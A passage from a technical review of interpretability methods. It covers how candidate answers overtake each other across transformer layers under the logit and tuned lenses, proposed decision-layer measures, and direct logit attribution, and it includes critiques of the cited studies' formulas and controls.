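The log-odds can cross zero more than once. Suppose Springfield trails at first, leads at layer 3, falls behind at layer 5 and leads again from layer 9 on. It first overtakes its competitor at layer 3 and last does so at layer 9. The first crossing may be an artifact of the lens, but if it is genuine, it marks the earliest layer where the state favoured the right answer. Balogh calls the first layer at which the correct token tops the whole vocabulary its "first lock-in". That name is too strong, because at about one in twelve positions in that study, the correct token loses the lead again by the end.

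In some settings, candidates commonly overtake each other more than once. *What do your logits know?* (2026) applied the tuned lens to three models that answer yes-or-no questions about images, and counted how often the favoured answer flipped between consecutive layers. The answers fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers. Adding noise to the image or asking about a less salient object produced more flips. On such inputs the first and last overtaking can be far apart, so a paper that reports a single layer for the overtaking needs to specify which one it means.

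Both also depend on a change of sign, however small, so a lead of 0.01 in log-odds, which gives a share of 50.25%, counts as much as a lead of 5. Requiring a minimum lead would make the count less sensitive to noise but would add another arbitrary threshold.

### Change of mind and time to decision

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, introduced two measures that reduce a whole trajectory to one number each. Write Δ(k) for the log-odds of the correct answer over the rival after layer k, L for the last layer, and m for the lowest value that Δ reaches at any layer. Then

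change of mind = 0 if m ≥ 0, and otherwise min(0, Δ(L)) − m

In the invented Illinois example, Δ runs −0.5, −1.5, −2.0, +0.5, +1.5. The lowest value is −2.0, and the final value is positive, so the minimum in the formula is 0 and the change of mind is 0 − (−2.0) = 2.0. This equals Chicago's largest lead because Chicago lost all of it.

Had Chicago won by 1.2, the change of mind would be −1.2 + 2.0 = 0.8, which is how far Chicago's lead fell from its peak. A positive value therefore doesn't imply that the correct answer won. If Springfield wins, the size of its final lead doesn't affect the result, which is 2.0 whether that lead is 1.5 or 15. A value of zero is ambiguous, because the wrong answer may never have led, or its lead may have been largest at the last layer. Because m comes from a single layer, one bad reading by the lens is enough to produce a large change of mind.

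Time to decision is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead of or level with the rival until the end. In the Illinois example it is layer 4. If the correct answer trailed at some point but finally won, time to decision is the layer of the last overtaking. If the correct answer loses, Hu and colleagues set time to decision to L, so a defeat gets the same value as a win in which the correct answer takes the lead only at the last layer.

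The formula they print doesn't match this description:

time to decision = max{k : Δ(j) ≥ 0 for every layer j ≥ k}

In the Illinois example, layers 4 and 5 both meet the condition, so the printed formula, which takes the maximum, gives 5. It would return the last layer whenever the correct answer wins, and because L is also assigned when it loses, every prompt would get the same value. The formula should take the minimum, since the paper describes the measure as the point at which the model "begins consistently preferring the correct answer" and reports results that differ between kinds of prompt. The version of 18 May 2025 still has the maximum, but this looks like a mistake in the notation rather than in the computation.

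Time to decision compares only two tokens, whereas the settling layer depends on which token ranks first in the whole vocabulary. To compare models, it makes sense to divide time to decision by the number of layers, since layer 20 is only about a sixth of the way through Llama-3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, and the smallest GPT-2 has just 12.

### Tempting wrong answers in 18 language models

Hu and colleagues examined whether models initially favour a wrong answer that would tempt people. They tested 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, three sizes from each of six families. They used only base models because fine-tuning can shift probability to tokens unrelated to the answer. In each domain, they compared items that have a tempting wrong answer with items whose wrong answer should tempt nobody, such as Marseilles for the capital of France.

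| Domain | Example of a tempting item (correct / wrong) | Tempting items | Other items | Larger change of mind on tempting items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | Illinois (Springfield / Chicago) | 42 | 20 | yes |
| Capitals, recognition | the same, with both cities named in the prompt | 42 | 20 | yes |
| Animal categories | whale (mammal / fish) | 6 | 13 | yes |
| Gender bias | a carpenter who is somebody's grandmother (woman / man) | 40 | 40 | no |
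| Syllogisms | logic and prior belief disagree (valid / invalid) | 48 | 144 | no |

Time to decision was generally later on the tempting items in all the domains. The change-of-mind effect, in which the wrong answer leads early, did not hold for gender bias or syllogisms.

Three models show the range of results on questions where a large city is a tempting wrong answer for the capital. GPT-2, the smallest of the three, ranked the large city above the capital at every layer. OLMo-2 13B ranked the large city higher in the intermediate layers and the capital higher in later ones, the two-stage pattern the study was designed to detect. Llama-3.1 405B ranked the capital higher at every layer. On questions like France's, all three ranked the right answer higher at every layer.

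Mid-size models had the highest change of mind on both tempting and other items, so temptation alone can't explain the peak. Part of it may follow from the definition, since a small model that never switches from the wrong answer can score close to zero, and a large model that never switches from the right one scores exactly zero. Differences in the scale of logits between models could also contribute, because change of mind is measured in log-odds. Time to decision avoids the scale problem because it depends only on the sign of the log-odds. It was earlier in the largest models for both kinds of item, and the gap between tempting and other items shrank with size.

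Some of the early leads may only reflect how well known the cities are. Chicago is better known than Springfield, and Paris is better known than Marseilles. A lens that overrates well-known names in early layers would put Chicago ahead on the first item and Paris ahead on the second, even if the model had not yet processed "Illinois" or "France". An earlier version of the paper, limited to three Llama-2 models, plots a useful control for visual comparison but leaves it out of the statistics. In the control, the same two cities are scored after only the words "The capital".

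In the gender bias and syllogism domains, every item uses the same two answer words, and each word is right in some items and wrong in others, so any fixed bias of the lens toward one word should largely cancel out. These are also the two domains where the change-of-mind effect failed. This could be a coincidence. Hu and colleagues class both as reasoning domains, and the Llama-2 models performed at about chance on the syllogisms, so there may have been little decision-making to observe.

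Hu and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the tuned lens on the models that have a trained one, and got similar results. But the comparison they show is of how well the trajectories predict human behaviour (the second experiment, below), so it doesn't establish that the two lenses place each overtaking at the same layer. On GPT-2 small, they can differ by one or two layers out of twelve.

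### A measure that counts only promotion

The same paper tries to separate a layer that raises the correct answer from one that lowers the rival. Let a be what the layer adds to the correct answer's logit and b what it adds to the rival's. The "boosting" score is

boost = [(a − b) + (|a| − |b|)] / √2

In the Illinois example, layer 5 has a = 1.2 and b = 0.2, which gives a score of 1.41. Layer 4 has a = 0.8 and b = −1.7, which gives only 1.13, although it changed the log-odds by 2.5 and made the correct answer overtake Chicago. Whenever a layer raises the correct answer and lowers the rival, b drops out of the formula and the score is √2 · a, so Chicago's fall of 1.7 adds nothing to layer 4's score.

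Detecting suppression requires subtracting the second bracket instead of adding it. Layer 4 then scores 2.40 and layer 5 scores 0. Hu and colleagues mention this reading in a footnote and say they did not observe layers of that type. But they analyze whole layers, each of which sums the outputs of many attention heads and a feed-forward part. A head that lowers Chicago's logit could easily go unnoticed if the rest of the layer raises it.

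### Predicting human answers and response times

The second experiment compared the trajectories with data from people. For the questions about capitals with a tempting wrong answer, 56 participants typed their answers while the program logged every keystroke, and 41 others chose between two cities. For animals, Hu and colleagues used an existing study in which 108 people moved a mouse to the right category. A mouse path that bends towards "fish" before reaching "mammal" is a sign of conflict. They also used existing data on syllogisms and on recognising distorted images, and for the images they used two vision models.

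From each model they took summaries of the whole trajectory, such as the total area under a curve or the layer of the largest change, and tested whether adding these improved a regression that already contained measures from the final layer. The summaries generally improved the regression for both accuracy and signs of effort, including when it contained measures from the midpoint layer instead.

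The earlier version gives test statistics for Llama-2 7B, corrected for about a thousand comparisons. For typed capitals, adding the summed reciprocal rank of the correct answer improved predictions of accuracy the most (F = 43.5). The layer with the largest rise in log-odds helped predict how often people pressed backspace (F = 20.5). When both cities appeared in the question, that layer was the best predictor of accuracy (F = 25.3). For animals, predictions improved most for response time and for the moment when the computer mouse accelerated most. The improvements were smaller for syllogisms (F at most 14.7), and on Llama-2 13B no measure helped.

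An F value indicates how clearly a measure helps, not how large the effect is. For size, a better guide is Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, who studied reading times for 81,957 words of English with ten models. They follow one word's surprisal, s(k), the negative log-probability of the word as decoded after layer k, and locate the centre of its changes:

D = [sum over k of v(k) · |s(k) − s(k−1)|] / [sum over k of |s(k) − s(k−1)|], with v(k) = (k − ½)/L

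A word whose surprisal changes mostly in the late layers has a D close to 1. People read such words, and the words after them, more slowly than equally surprising words with a low D. Adding D improved predictions of reading times only about 2% as much as adding final-layer surprisal did. In the corpus where GPT-2 showed the clearest effect, words with a D one standard deviation higher took about 1% longer to read. In the largest corpus, a complete novel, adding D improved predictions by almost nothing.

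Riccio and Maturo's controls are stricter than those of Hu and colleagues. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the gain, and untrained networks didn't produce one. Single landmarks, namely the settling layer, the layer with the largest drop in surprisal, and the layer after which surprisal stays near its final value, each added nothing on their own. Time to decision is also a single landmark, although it tracks a pair of candidates, so it may well discard most of the information in a trajectory that is useful for this purpose. They also note that the released tuned lenses they used are severely undertrained, according to the lenses' creators.

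None of this shows that a model thinks like a person. The same items may be hard for models and people for a shared reason, such as having encountered "Chicago" far more often than "Springfield". Predictions can also be good without two competing answers. On the distorted images, where no particular wrong answer competes, the larger vision model's summed uncertainty improved the prediction of accuracy in 94% of comparisons. The earlier version of Hu and colleagues' paper describes the results as prediction and not yet explanation, which seems right.

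The model also runs every layer for every token, however easy, while a person can answer early, so layers are not equivalent to moments in time. Their order does partly match the order of human responses. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi et al. (2025) found that earlier layers match fast measures such as gaze duration, and later layers match slower ones such as the N400, a brain response that peaks about 0.4 seconds after a word. But in *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi et al. (2026) found that even the later layers, which fit difficult sentences best, underestimated how much effort people needed to read those sentences. A more direct test would be to vary how much computation a prediction needs while holding its final probability fixed, as Riccio and Maturo propose, and measure whether reading slows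 down.

### Answers that are not single tokens

Most answers that people care about are longer than one token. Hu and colleagues score only the first token of each answer in their trajectories, but judge accuracy by the total probability of all its tokens, so a model could count as correct on an item where its first-token log-odds end below zero. The first token can also be ambiguous. If a model splits "Springfield" into "Spring" and "field", the trajectory for "Springfield" also includes support for the season.

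Answers that share a first token cause a worse problem. If "New York" and "New Orleans" both start with the token "New", their log-odds are exactly zero at every layer. Zero counts as non-negative in both measures above, so the change of mind is 0, the time to decision is layer 1, and the item is recorded as an instant correct decision. Researchers can exclude such items, or they can add "New" to the prompt and compare the next tokens, though this comparison measures something slightly different.

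The alternative is to score the whole answer at each layer. Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, a method for correcting false answers, runs the model once per candidate with the candidate's text appended, decodes every layer at each of its tokens, and averages the log-probabilities:

score of answer c after layer k = (1/n) · [sum over its n tokens of log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens), decoded after layer k]

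Dividing by n keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long, but it can change which candidate leads. Suppose that after some layer "Spring" has a probability of 0.1, "field" has a probability of 0.9 given "Spring", and the single token "Chicago" has a probability of 0.2. "Springfield" then has a probability of 0.09, so Chicago leads. But Springfield leads on average log-probability, with −1.20 to Chicago's −1.61, because its easily predicted second token raises its average. Riccio and Maturo sum without dividing, which suits their purpose because they never compare words of different lengths as rivals. Under either rule, the second token's score comes from a later position, where the model already has "Spring" as input, so the curve no longer follows a single prediction.

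Spelling variants can split a candidate's probability across several tokens. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space or capital letter. If two forms of "yes" have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15 and "no" has 0.30, "no" is more probable than either form of "yes" but less probable than the two combined. Adding the variants' probabilities before taking log-odds corrects for this. Averaging their logits would be wrong, because a rare variant would lower its word's score. The typing experiment scored people's answers more leniently than the models', accepting "springfield" without a capital as correct.

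### What averages hide

Published trajectories are mostly averages over many prompts, which can hide an overtaking. For example, if two prompts have log-odds of −2 and +3 at layer 10, and +2 and +3 at layer 20, the average rises from +0.5 to +2.5 and never crosses zero, even though the correct answer overtook its competitor on the first prompt. Computing the change of mind for each prompt and then averaging gives 1.0 instead of 0. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found no mid-layer reversal in Llama-3.1-70B on prompts in which a user states an opinion, but it used a curve averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, so the result doesn't show how many individual prompts reversed.

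Some studies guard against this. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks the four options of multiple-choice questions at every layer and reports both the mean and the standard deviation across questions. But it groups the options by their rank at the final layer, so the curves must separate by the end, and only the layer where they separate is informative. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) first used a median over prompts to find the last layer at which patching in another prompt's state had almost no effect on the answer. It then looked for the last layer at which patching didn't shift the answer even halfway for any prompt. Both criteria gave the same layer in each of the three models (16, 17 and 27), so a few unusual prompts can't have produced the result.

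Individual trajectories can differ too much for any average to represent them. In one of Ranade's examples, the correct answer to a question about a birthplace, "Vestfold", is strongest in the earliest layers and then steadily weakens relative to "born in Oslo". In another, the question is what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name. The correct reply, that cats can't ask, takes the lead only at an intermediate layer, and "catnip" overtakes it by the final layer.

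Several other wrong answers to the cat question also remain competitive, so measuring the correct answer's log-odds against "catnip" alone could show it ahead at a layer where a third answer leads both. Comparing the correct answer with its strongest rival at each layer avoids this, provided one also records which rival that was, since a sudden drop in the curve may only mean that a different wrong answer has become the strongest.

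## The usual course from common words to a settled answer

On most prompts, very common words lead in the early layers, words that fit the context replace them in later layers, and the eventual output then takes the lead and keeps it. Researchers disagree about whether the early common words are predictions and whether the final change happens gradually or within a single layer.

### Common words in the early layers

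Gupta, Yeung and colleagues traced this sequence with the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026, first released in October 2025). They cut passages of English Wikipedia at random points, gave the text before the cut to four models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B), and recorded the top candidate after every layer. They sorted these candidates by how common each token is in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens, which include "the", make up about a quarter of the text.

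In Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten tokens ranked first in more than 75% of cases after the first layer, but in only about a third after the last. When one of them ranked first after the first layer, the model's final prediction was a different token about 80% of the time. Rarer tokens that ranked first this early almost never remained the top prediction at the end. Any change of token counts here, whether from "the" to "a" or from "the" to "Springfield".

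Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how little information an early state contains. Few attention layers have brought in information from the rest of the prompt, and the middle feed-forward layers have not yet retrieved any facts, so a common token is the best guess. The early states probably still contain something about the prompt. "The" makes up only 4–5% of the text, so a lens that always predicted it would probably be right less often than the 20% of early leaders that survive.

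The timing also depends on the kind of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top at about layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easy words need less computation. But if "the" leads by default on most prompts, it will reach the top early whenever it is also the final prediction, even if the early layers did nothing to select it. They also measured the *last* layer at which each word entered the top ranks and got similar results, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a default that is never displaced has no later entry.

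In names of several tokens, the later tokens tend to become the top prediction at earlier layers. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once the model has "New York" in its input, few tokens other than "City" are likely to come next.

### Are the early common words guesses?

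The common words lead under the tuned lens but not under the logit lens, whose top predictions in the early layers are mostly tokens outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues argue that the logit lens can't decode early states, and that its errors naturally fall among the less common tokens because there are tens of thousands of them. Given the biases that Belrose and colleagues measured, this is a good reason to distrust the logit lens here, but it doesn't show that the tuned lens is right.

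If an early state contained no information about the next token, a tuned lens trained to match the model's output would do best by giving the model's average output distribution on every prompt. The most common output token would then rank first on every prompt, even though the state did not favour any token.

Gupta and colleagues compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average at the final layer of Pythia-6.9B, and the two matched closely. This doesn't rule out that the lens favors common words in early layers because it falls back on averages, since a lens that had learned only the average distribution would match even better. Gupta and colleagues also argue that a bias from training should appear at every layer, since the training objective is always the same, whereas common words dominate only early on. But later states contain more information for the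 lens to use, so it would rely less on averages there anyway.

The retrained lens is better evidence. Its training objective gave "the" a thousandth of its usual weight, which put it on a par with much rarer tokens. A lens that had only learned word frequencies should then have stopped ranking "the" first. But in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top prediction, which suggests that the bias toward it is in the states themselves. The test covers only one token, however. A simple further check would be to apply each lens to the average state of its layer. If "the" also ranked first there, its lead would be a default that is the same for every prompt.

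Under either explanation, a lead of "the" over "Springfield" in early layers mostly means that the hidden state doesn't yet contain much information about the capital of Illinois.

### The valid options, then the choice

Prompts with a fixed set of answers show more of what happens next. Gupta and colleagues used four such tasks, including MMLU (knowledge questions with options A to D) and film reviews to label "positive" or "negative". Each prompt began with four solved examples. On average, the valid options climbed into the top ranks within the first half of the model, and their order changed later. On MMLU, the top-ranked option changed repeatedly, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer. A preference for one label can look like an early choice of answer, so it helps to test each question with the correct answer under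 every label.

An activation patching test supports the division into two phases without using a lens. Gupta and colleagues took the state at the last position of a film-review prompt and copied it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. When they patched an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter from A to D. The patch left the MMLU question intact at the earlier positions, so later attention heads could still retrieve the options from there. When they patched a later layer, the model answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative".

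The test shows roughly when the last position becomes tied to one kind of answer. It doesn't show that the choice between "positive" and "negative" comes later, because the patching results would look the same if that choice happened in the layer that first raised both words.

They also used the tuned lens to define a transition layer, the first layer at which the valid options fill all the top ranks. This layer matched the switch in the patching test in three models but not in Llama3-8B. In that model, "neutral" stayed among the leading candidates for the reviews, and a lower-case letter sometimes took one of the top four places on MMLU. A single synonym or spelling variant in the top ranks is enough to delay the measured transition.

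Testing the choice itself requires a patch between two prompts with the same options but different answers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* reports such a test, in which the correct option moves, for example, from A to B. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching in the state after layer 24 was enough to switch the answer, while states from earlier layers had little or no effect. Under the logit lens, the winning letter made its largest gains at layers 26 and 29. The answer was therefore fixed a few layers before its main rise under the lens. The decisive layers were similar across datasets but differed between models and with the number of solved examples in the prompt.

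When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes favoured the usual A, B, C and D first and switched to the given letters only in later layers. This switch between sets of labels doesn't show which option the model favours as the answer.

### The order in which the top ranks settle

The settling layer is the one after which the token in first place no longer changes. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended this definition to lower ranks in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, where the k-th settling layer is the one after which the token in place k no longer changes. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. On average, the top five places settled in order from first to fifth. An image model showed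 the same pattern, and a speech model showed it for the first three places.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works on one place in the ranking at a time and moves on when an internal switch flips. They argue that this challenges the view of prediction as gradual refinement. But the places could also settle in order without a switch. Among tens of thousands of scores, the highest few usually lie further apart than those just below them. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the average gap between the k-th score and the next would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/k. A small change in a late layer would then reorder fourth and fifth place more easily than first and second. This explanation also fits the paper's surprising finding that an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights settles its top four places in order too.

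The main evidence for a switch comes from copying states between positions. In one text, "artist" was the final prediction at two positions, but it settled at layer 25 in the first and layer 40 in the second. When the researchers fed the output of layer 25 from the first position into layer 26 at the second, "artist" settled there at layer 26. Copying states from before the settling layer almost never had this effect. But a state in which "artist" already has a firm lead would carry that lead to the new position, so a separate signal to move on isn't needed to explain the result.

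The layer at which the second-place token settles may still help indicate whether that token is correct. When GPT2-XL's top prediction was wrong, the second-place token was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, compared with 17% if it had reached second place only at the last layer. Some of this difference may come from easier prompts, on which every rank settles sooner.

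All of these analyses leave out positions where the top token settled more than 85% of the way through the layers. In GPT2-XL that limit falls just after layer 40, so the rule would exclude the paper's "toy" example. In some newer models, it would exclude most of the data. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026, a different Hu from the change-of-mind study) measured settling layers in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. In gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the median token settled 87% of the way through, and 85% of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers.

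In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, only 33% of tokens settled that late. Repetition may explain part of this, because the model fell into a loop in one run, producing only 45 distinct tokens out of 2,048, and the next token in a loop is easy to predict. Hu also found that probability concentrated on a few tokens before the top one settled. Hu suggests that the runners-up settle last, but relies on Lioubashevski and colleagues for this rather than testing it again.

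The number of layers between a token first becoming the top prediction and settling there also depends on the prompt. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) tested a model with several documents and a question that only one of them answered. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt, the correct answer first became the top prediction at about the usual layer but took many more layers to settle.

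### One fixed layer for the decision?

*The Hard Decision Layer* makes a stronger claim: each model has a fixed layer at which it commits to an answer in multiple-choice tasks. The study applied the logit lens to four models and four datasets, with 100 questions from each dataset. Among the four letters, the eventual winner would have an average rank of 2.5 if the order were random. The hard decision layer is the one where this average drops most steeply. (The printed formula has the sign reversed and would select the steepest rise.)

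The table gives this layer for each dataset. The accuracies and ranks are for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

| Model (number of layers) | Decision layer: QASC / MMLU-Pro / CommonsenseQA / SuperGPQA | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Winner's average rank, one layer before → at the decision layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (36) | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42 → 1.01 |
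| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 18 / 18 / 18 / 23 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54 → 1.52 |
| Granite-3.3-2B (40) | 32 / 32 / 32 / 33 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45 → 1.73 |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97 → 1.36 |

Any falling curve has a steepest step, so this definition gives a "decision layer" even for a model whose prediction settles gradually. The size of the step shows how abrupt the change is. In Qwen the step is very large, with the eventual winner going from a nearly random rank to first place on almost every question. Accuracy barely changes afterwards.

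Llama's choice is far from complete at layer 18. On MMLU-Pro, the eventual winner's average rank at that layer is still 1.97, so at least about a third of the winners are not yet in first place. Accuracy also rises by 14 to 17 points after layer 18 on the three datasets where that is the decision layer. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the decision layer is 23, and accuracy falls from 0.41 to 0.32 after that layer, which is consistent with some late reversals replacing right answers with wrong ones. But 0.32 on 100 questions is hard to distinguish from the 0.25 expected by chance, so this exception is weak evidence against a fixed layer. After fine-tuning, Llama's decision layer on SuperGPQA was also 18.

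Two captions describe the "before" and "after" accuracies differently. One describes them as averages over all earlier and all later layers, while the other describes the same kind of values as readings at two neighbouring layers. If they are averages, even a steady climb would produce a large difference. For example, an accuracy that rises in a straight line from 0.25 to 0.85 averages 0.40 over the first half of the layers and 0.70 over the second. Qwen's accuracy on CommonsenseQA can't have climbed steadily, because it averages close to chance before layer 25 and matches its final value after it. Llama's numbers could easily come from a steady climb.

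The steepest drop thus occurs at a fairly stable location within each model, but the choice is nearly complete at that point only in Qwen. Even Qwen's jump depends on the labels. On QASC, a set of science questions, Qwen's accuracy with letters as labels was 0.70 after layer 25 and 0.72 at the end. With Roman numerals, it was 0.57 after layer 25 and rose to 0.77 by the end.

### Choosing an option and attaching its letter

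The labels matter because the study measures only their scores, and only at the last position. The model may have chosen an option earlier, while processing the list. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to identify the winning option from the states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The classifiers could identify it from the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but at the positions just before the answer, their accuracy rose sharply only in later layers.

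Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in the same order. The classifiers at the line break could still identify the winning option's place in the list, but not its new letter. Close to the answer, the late layers revealed the letter but no longer the place. The two models apparently select an option first and attach its letter later. A sharp jump at the last position, like Qwen's at layer 25, may therefore show when the letter appears rather than when the model chooses the answer. A trajectory recorded only at the last position can't distinguish these two events.

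### Why the change looks gradual in some studies and abrupt in others

Open questions avoid the problem of letters. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) asked four models 2,256 questions with 62 recurring answers, and measured the states without decoding them into tokens. For every layer and every answer, such as "Argentina", Rana averaged the last-position states of the questions that the model had answered that way. Rana then counted how often the state for a new question was closest to the average for the answer the model gave.

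In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The other three models had a similar jump at a single layer, located 62% to 71% of the way through the network. The jump was much smaller for questions about sports, the only ones whose answers were not names. Late in the network, removing the directions that the unembedding uses for the answer words made almost no difference, so the states contain information about the answer beyond what its logit reflects.

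The answer became identifiable within one layer, at the jump, but the states kept gathering more closely around their answers' averages for about ten layers afterwards. Their effect on the output also grew with depth. Rana took questions the model had answered wrongly and shifted the state from the average for the wrong answer towards the average for the right one. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the errors. After the jump, it worked more often in later layers, and it corrected 83% to 97% of errors at nine-tenths of the depth.

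A runner-up can already be close at the jump. The model answered some questions wrongly but picked the right option when Rana showed it a list. For these, the right answer's average was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state at the layer of the jump. For other questions it got wrong, the right answer's average typically ranked between fourth and eighth.

Averaging over prompts accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose the winner takes the lead in a single step on each of 100 prompts, with five prompts switching at every layer from 11 to 30. The share of prompts on which the winner leads then rises by five percentage points per layer, although no prompt changed gradually. If all 100 switched at layer 18, the share would jump there. Multiple-choice prompts have the same format and labels, so they tend to switch at similar layers. In ordinary text the switches are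 more spread out, because words like "the" can lead from the start while nouns take the lead late. Balogh's results for GPT-2 small fall between these two patterns, as accuracy rises slowly at first and faster at layers 7 to 9.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of lens. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, while *The Hard Decision Layer* used the logit lens. The tuned lens tends to show the winning token earlier, and so to spread its rise over more layers. To measure how much of the abruptness comes from the model, one could run both lenses on the same multiple-choice questions and plot the layer where each question's answer settles, instead of an average curve.

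## What each component adds to a candidate's score

A trajectory shows the layer where Springfield passed Chicago, but not which part of that layer changed either score. Since the final state is a sum, direct logit attribution can split each logit into one number per component.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

The method treats the divisor of the final normalisation, σ, as a constant taken from the model's actual run. If a component adds the vector c to the residual stream, then

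contribution of c to token w = c · u(w) / σ

These contributions, including the embedding's, add up to the logit of w, apart from constant terms. Replacing u(w) with u(A) − u(B) gives each component's contribution to the log-odds of A over B.

At layer 4 of the invented Illinois model, the log-odds rise by 2.5, of which 0.8 comes from raising Springfield and 1.7 from lowering Chicago. Suppose the layer has two attention heads and a feed-forward part:

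| Component of layer 4 | Springfield | Chicago | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | +0.1 | −1.9 | +2.0 |
| Head 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Feed-forward part | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Whole layer | +0.8 | −1.7 | +2.5 |

The feed-forward part raises Springfield's logit the most but accounts for only a fifth of the change in log-odds. Head 1 hardly affects Springfield's logit, but without it Springfield would still trail by 1.5 after this layer.

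The same calculation works for the whole vocabulary. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) multiplies a component's output by the unembedding and lists the highest tokens as promoted and the lowest as suppressed. On a prompt about a war that began in 1732, the feed-forward part of layer 10 in OPT-125m raised the scores of numbers above 32, so the model predicted an end date after the start. In another example, neurons in layer 5 lowered the score of the token the model had just read. In OPT-125m, as in some other models, the logit lens often returns the input token, so some later component has to remove it.

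*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports that an ordinary transformer spreads a token's attribution over about a thousand small pieces, so it is worth checking how much of the log-odds the top few components account for.

### The error from holding the normalisation fixed

*ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts stored in models, states as a theorem that each neuron's contribution to a logit is strictly additive and independent of the other neurons. Its derivation leaves out the final normalisation. Removing a component would also change that normalisation's σ, and therefore every logit.

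Suppose the final state's dot product with Springfield's column is 12 and σ is 2, which gives a logit of 6. A component supplies 1.2 of the 12, so its attribution is 0.6. Removing it also makes the state slightly smaller, which lowers σ. If σ drops to 1.9, the new logit is 10.8 / 1.9, or about 5.7, and the component's true direct effect is only about 0.3. If σ drops to 1.8, the logit stays at 6 and the component has no direct effect.

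Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They subtracted each head's output from the final state, normalised again, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's attribution. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the actual change. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a constant divisor, which made predictions slightly worse but reduced the error to zero.

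The 49% figure applies to single logits. For log-odds, a change in σ only rescales the lead that remains without the component, so the error is proportional to that lead. Direct logit attribution is therefore more accurate when removing the component would leave the two candidates nearly tied than when it would leave one far ahead.

### Feed-forward layers as weighted sums of fixed vectors

If neuron i in a feed-forward layer has the fixed output vector v(i) and the weight m(i) on the current prompt, the layer adds

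m(1) v(1) + m(2) v(2) + … + m(n) v(n)

so neuron i contributes m(i) · [v(i) · u(w)] / σ to the logit of w. The part in square brackets doesn't depend on the prompt, so researchers can rank the whole vocabulary for each neuron from the model's weights alone.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, for the 12-layer GPT-2 and for WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They sampled ten vectors per layer and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and those for another included "which", "whose" and "whom". In GPT-2, the students assigned 37% of the top tokens to a recognisable group, compared with 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, they assigned 55%,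 compared with 23% for random vectors.

An intervention showed that these readings partly predict how the vectors affect the model's output. Geva and colleagues picked ten vectors whose top tokens included words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their weights at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model's general predictions got somewhat worse, and perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

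They then asked whether the leader changes because feed-forward layers raise the new leader's score or lower the old one's. At each change in a 24-layer GPT-2, they took the ten neurons with the largest outputs and recorded how much these neurons added to the score of the token in question.

| Token in GPT-2 | Highest of the ten | Mean | Lowest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the lead and kept it | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
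| Lost the lead | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

Feed-forward layers made almost no net change to the scores of tokens that lost the lead, so Geva and colleagues concluded that these layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and that old leaders fall behind because others rise. In WikiLM, however, the mean scores were close to zero for both kinds of token, and only the highest scores supported this conclusion.

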